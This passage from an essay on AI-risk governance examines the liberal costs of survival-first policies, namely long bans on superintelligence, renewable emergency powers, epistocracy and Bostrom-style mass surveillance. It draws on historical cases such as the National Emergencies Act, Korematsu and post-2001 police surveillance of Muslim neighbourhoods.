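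Their criticism of "faint-hearted" liberalism applies to many survival-first policies. They use the term for proposals that sound liberal in the abstract but might require coercion in practice. One example is the long reflection on humanity's future that Ord recommends, which might last for centuries. They calculate that an economy growing 3% a year would become about 360 times larger in 200 years. A government that wanted people to finish reflecting before such changes took place would have to block even modest growth for generations. Supporters of a long ban on superintelligence should also say what officials would be allowed to do to someone who kept working on it in secret.

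### Whether temporary powers end

A government could try to limit the danger by making its new powers temporary. Past emergency laws suggest that how well this works depends heavily on the details.

Under the U.S. National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it for more than 45 years. The act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress has mostly not done so. In 2019 it voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution, and too few members voted to override the veto.

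Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 lasted, in successive versions, for about 25 years, until Parliament replaced it with a permanent law. But most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had expired by March 2022. The US Congress repeatedly extended a 2001 power to collect business records, then let it lapse in March 2020.

A time limit is therefore stronger if a power ends unless legislators vote to keep it than if the official who uses the power can renew it. It probably also helps if people can see that the danger has passed. Covid infections and deaths fell after 2020, but nobody could point to a similar decline in the risk from superintelligence, which might grow as computers improved, so legislators could always find a reason to renew an AI emergency. They could make this harder by requiring a larger majority at each renewal, or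 by requiring officials to show what the power had achieved.

Courts can help, but judges often defer to the government when they most need to be independent. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that excluded people of Japanese descent from much of the West Coast. The government had removed about 120,000 people from their homes, most of them American citizens. In the pandemic cases, judges could at least compare rules for churches with rules for shops. If the evidence for an AI emergency were secret, they might have nothing to compare. A law could let judges and security-cleared opposing lawyers examine the evidence, and could end the emergency power automatically if the government refused to show it.

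### Burdens that money cannot repay

A government can compensate a company for sales lost to a safety rule with a subsidy or a tax cut, but it is much harder to compensate someone for losing an equal vote. She loses, among other things, her standing as a citizen whose judgment counts as much as anyone else's, and money from the people who now outvote her would not restore it. Porter and Gibbons argue that unequal political power need not deny anyone's equal moral status, since judges already have powers that other citizens lack. But others may compete for a judge's office, while an epistocracy could make some adults permanent political inferiors.

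She may also be unable to make the government keep paying. Goldstein and Salib describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite promises to share its wealth with the poor to avoid a revolution. The poor do not believe the promise, because the elite can break it once the danger has passed. Giving them the vote makes the promise credible. Taking away the vote should make such promises less credible, so any compensation would depend on the goodwill of the people who had gained power.

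Surveillance also burdens some people more than others, even if everyone wears the same tag. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million might be willing to commit mass destruction despite any threat of punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is at least 8,000. If software wrongly flagged one innocent person in every thousand, it would flag about eight million, or roughly 1,000 for each person who was actually dangerous. If its error rate were twice as high for speakers of a minority language, they would be twice as likely as others to be visited by the police by mistake.

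Officials may also choose to watch some groups more closely than others. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a New York police unit mapped Muslim neighbourhoods and sent plainclothes officers to listen in cafés and shops. A senior commander testified in 2012 that the unit's work had produced no leads during his six years in charge. The unit's work burdened the people under surveillance and seems to have protected nobody.

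Some of these burdens are failures of neutrality in the strict sense. A compulsory camera might be impossible to accept for an Orthodox Jew who avoids using electrical devices on the Sabbath, an Amish farmer who objects to photographs, or a monk who has vowed to live in seclusion. An exemption would be hard to grant because Bostrom's system is meant to catch a single attacker anywhere, and an attacker could claim to be religious. Like the soccer association's ban on head coverings, the rule could be adopted sincerely and apply to everyone while making a few ways of life nearly impossible.

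A government can avoid many of these problems by watching dangerous equipment instead of people. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre learn little about anyone's religion, friends or politics. If a government did need to watch people, it could require a warrant, delete recordings quickly and publish the number of false alarms for each group. Those steps would not help someone it had already imprisoned by mistake. In 1988 Congress apologised to the Japanese Americans whom the government had interned and granted $20,000 to each survivor, but more than 40 years had passed and many of the internees had died.
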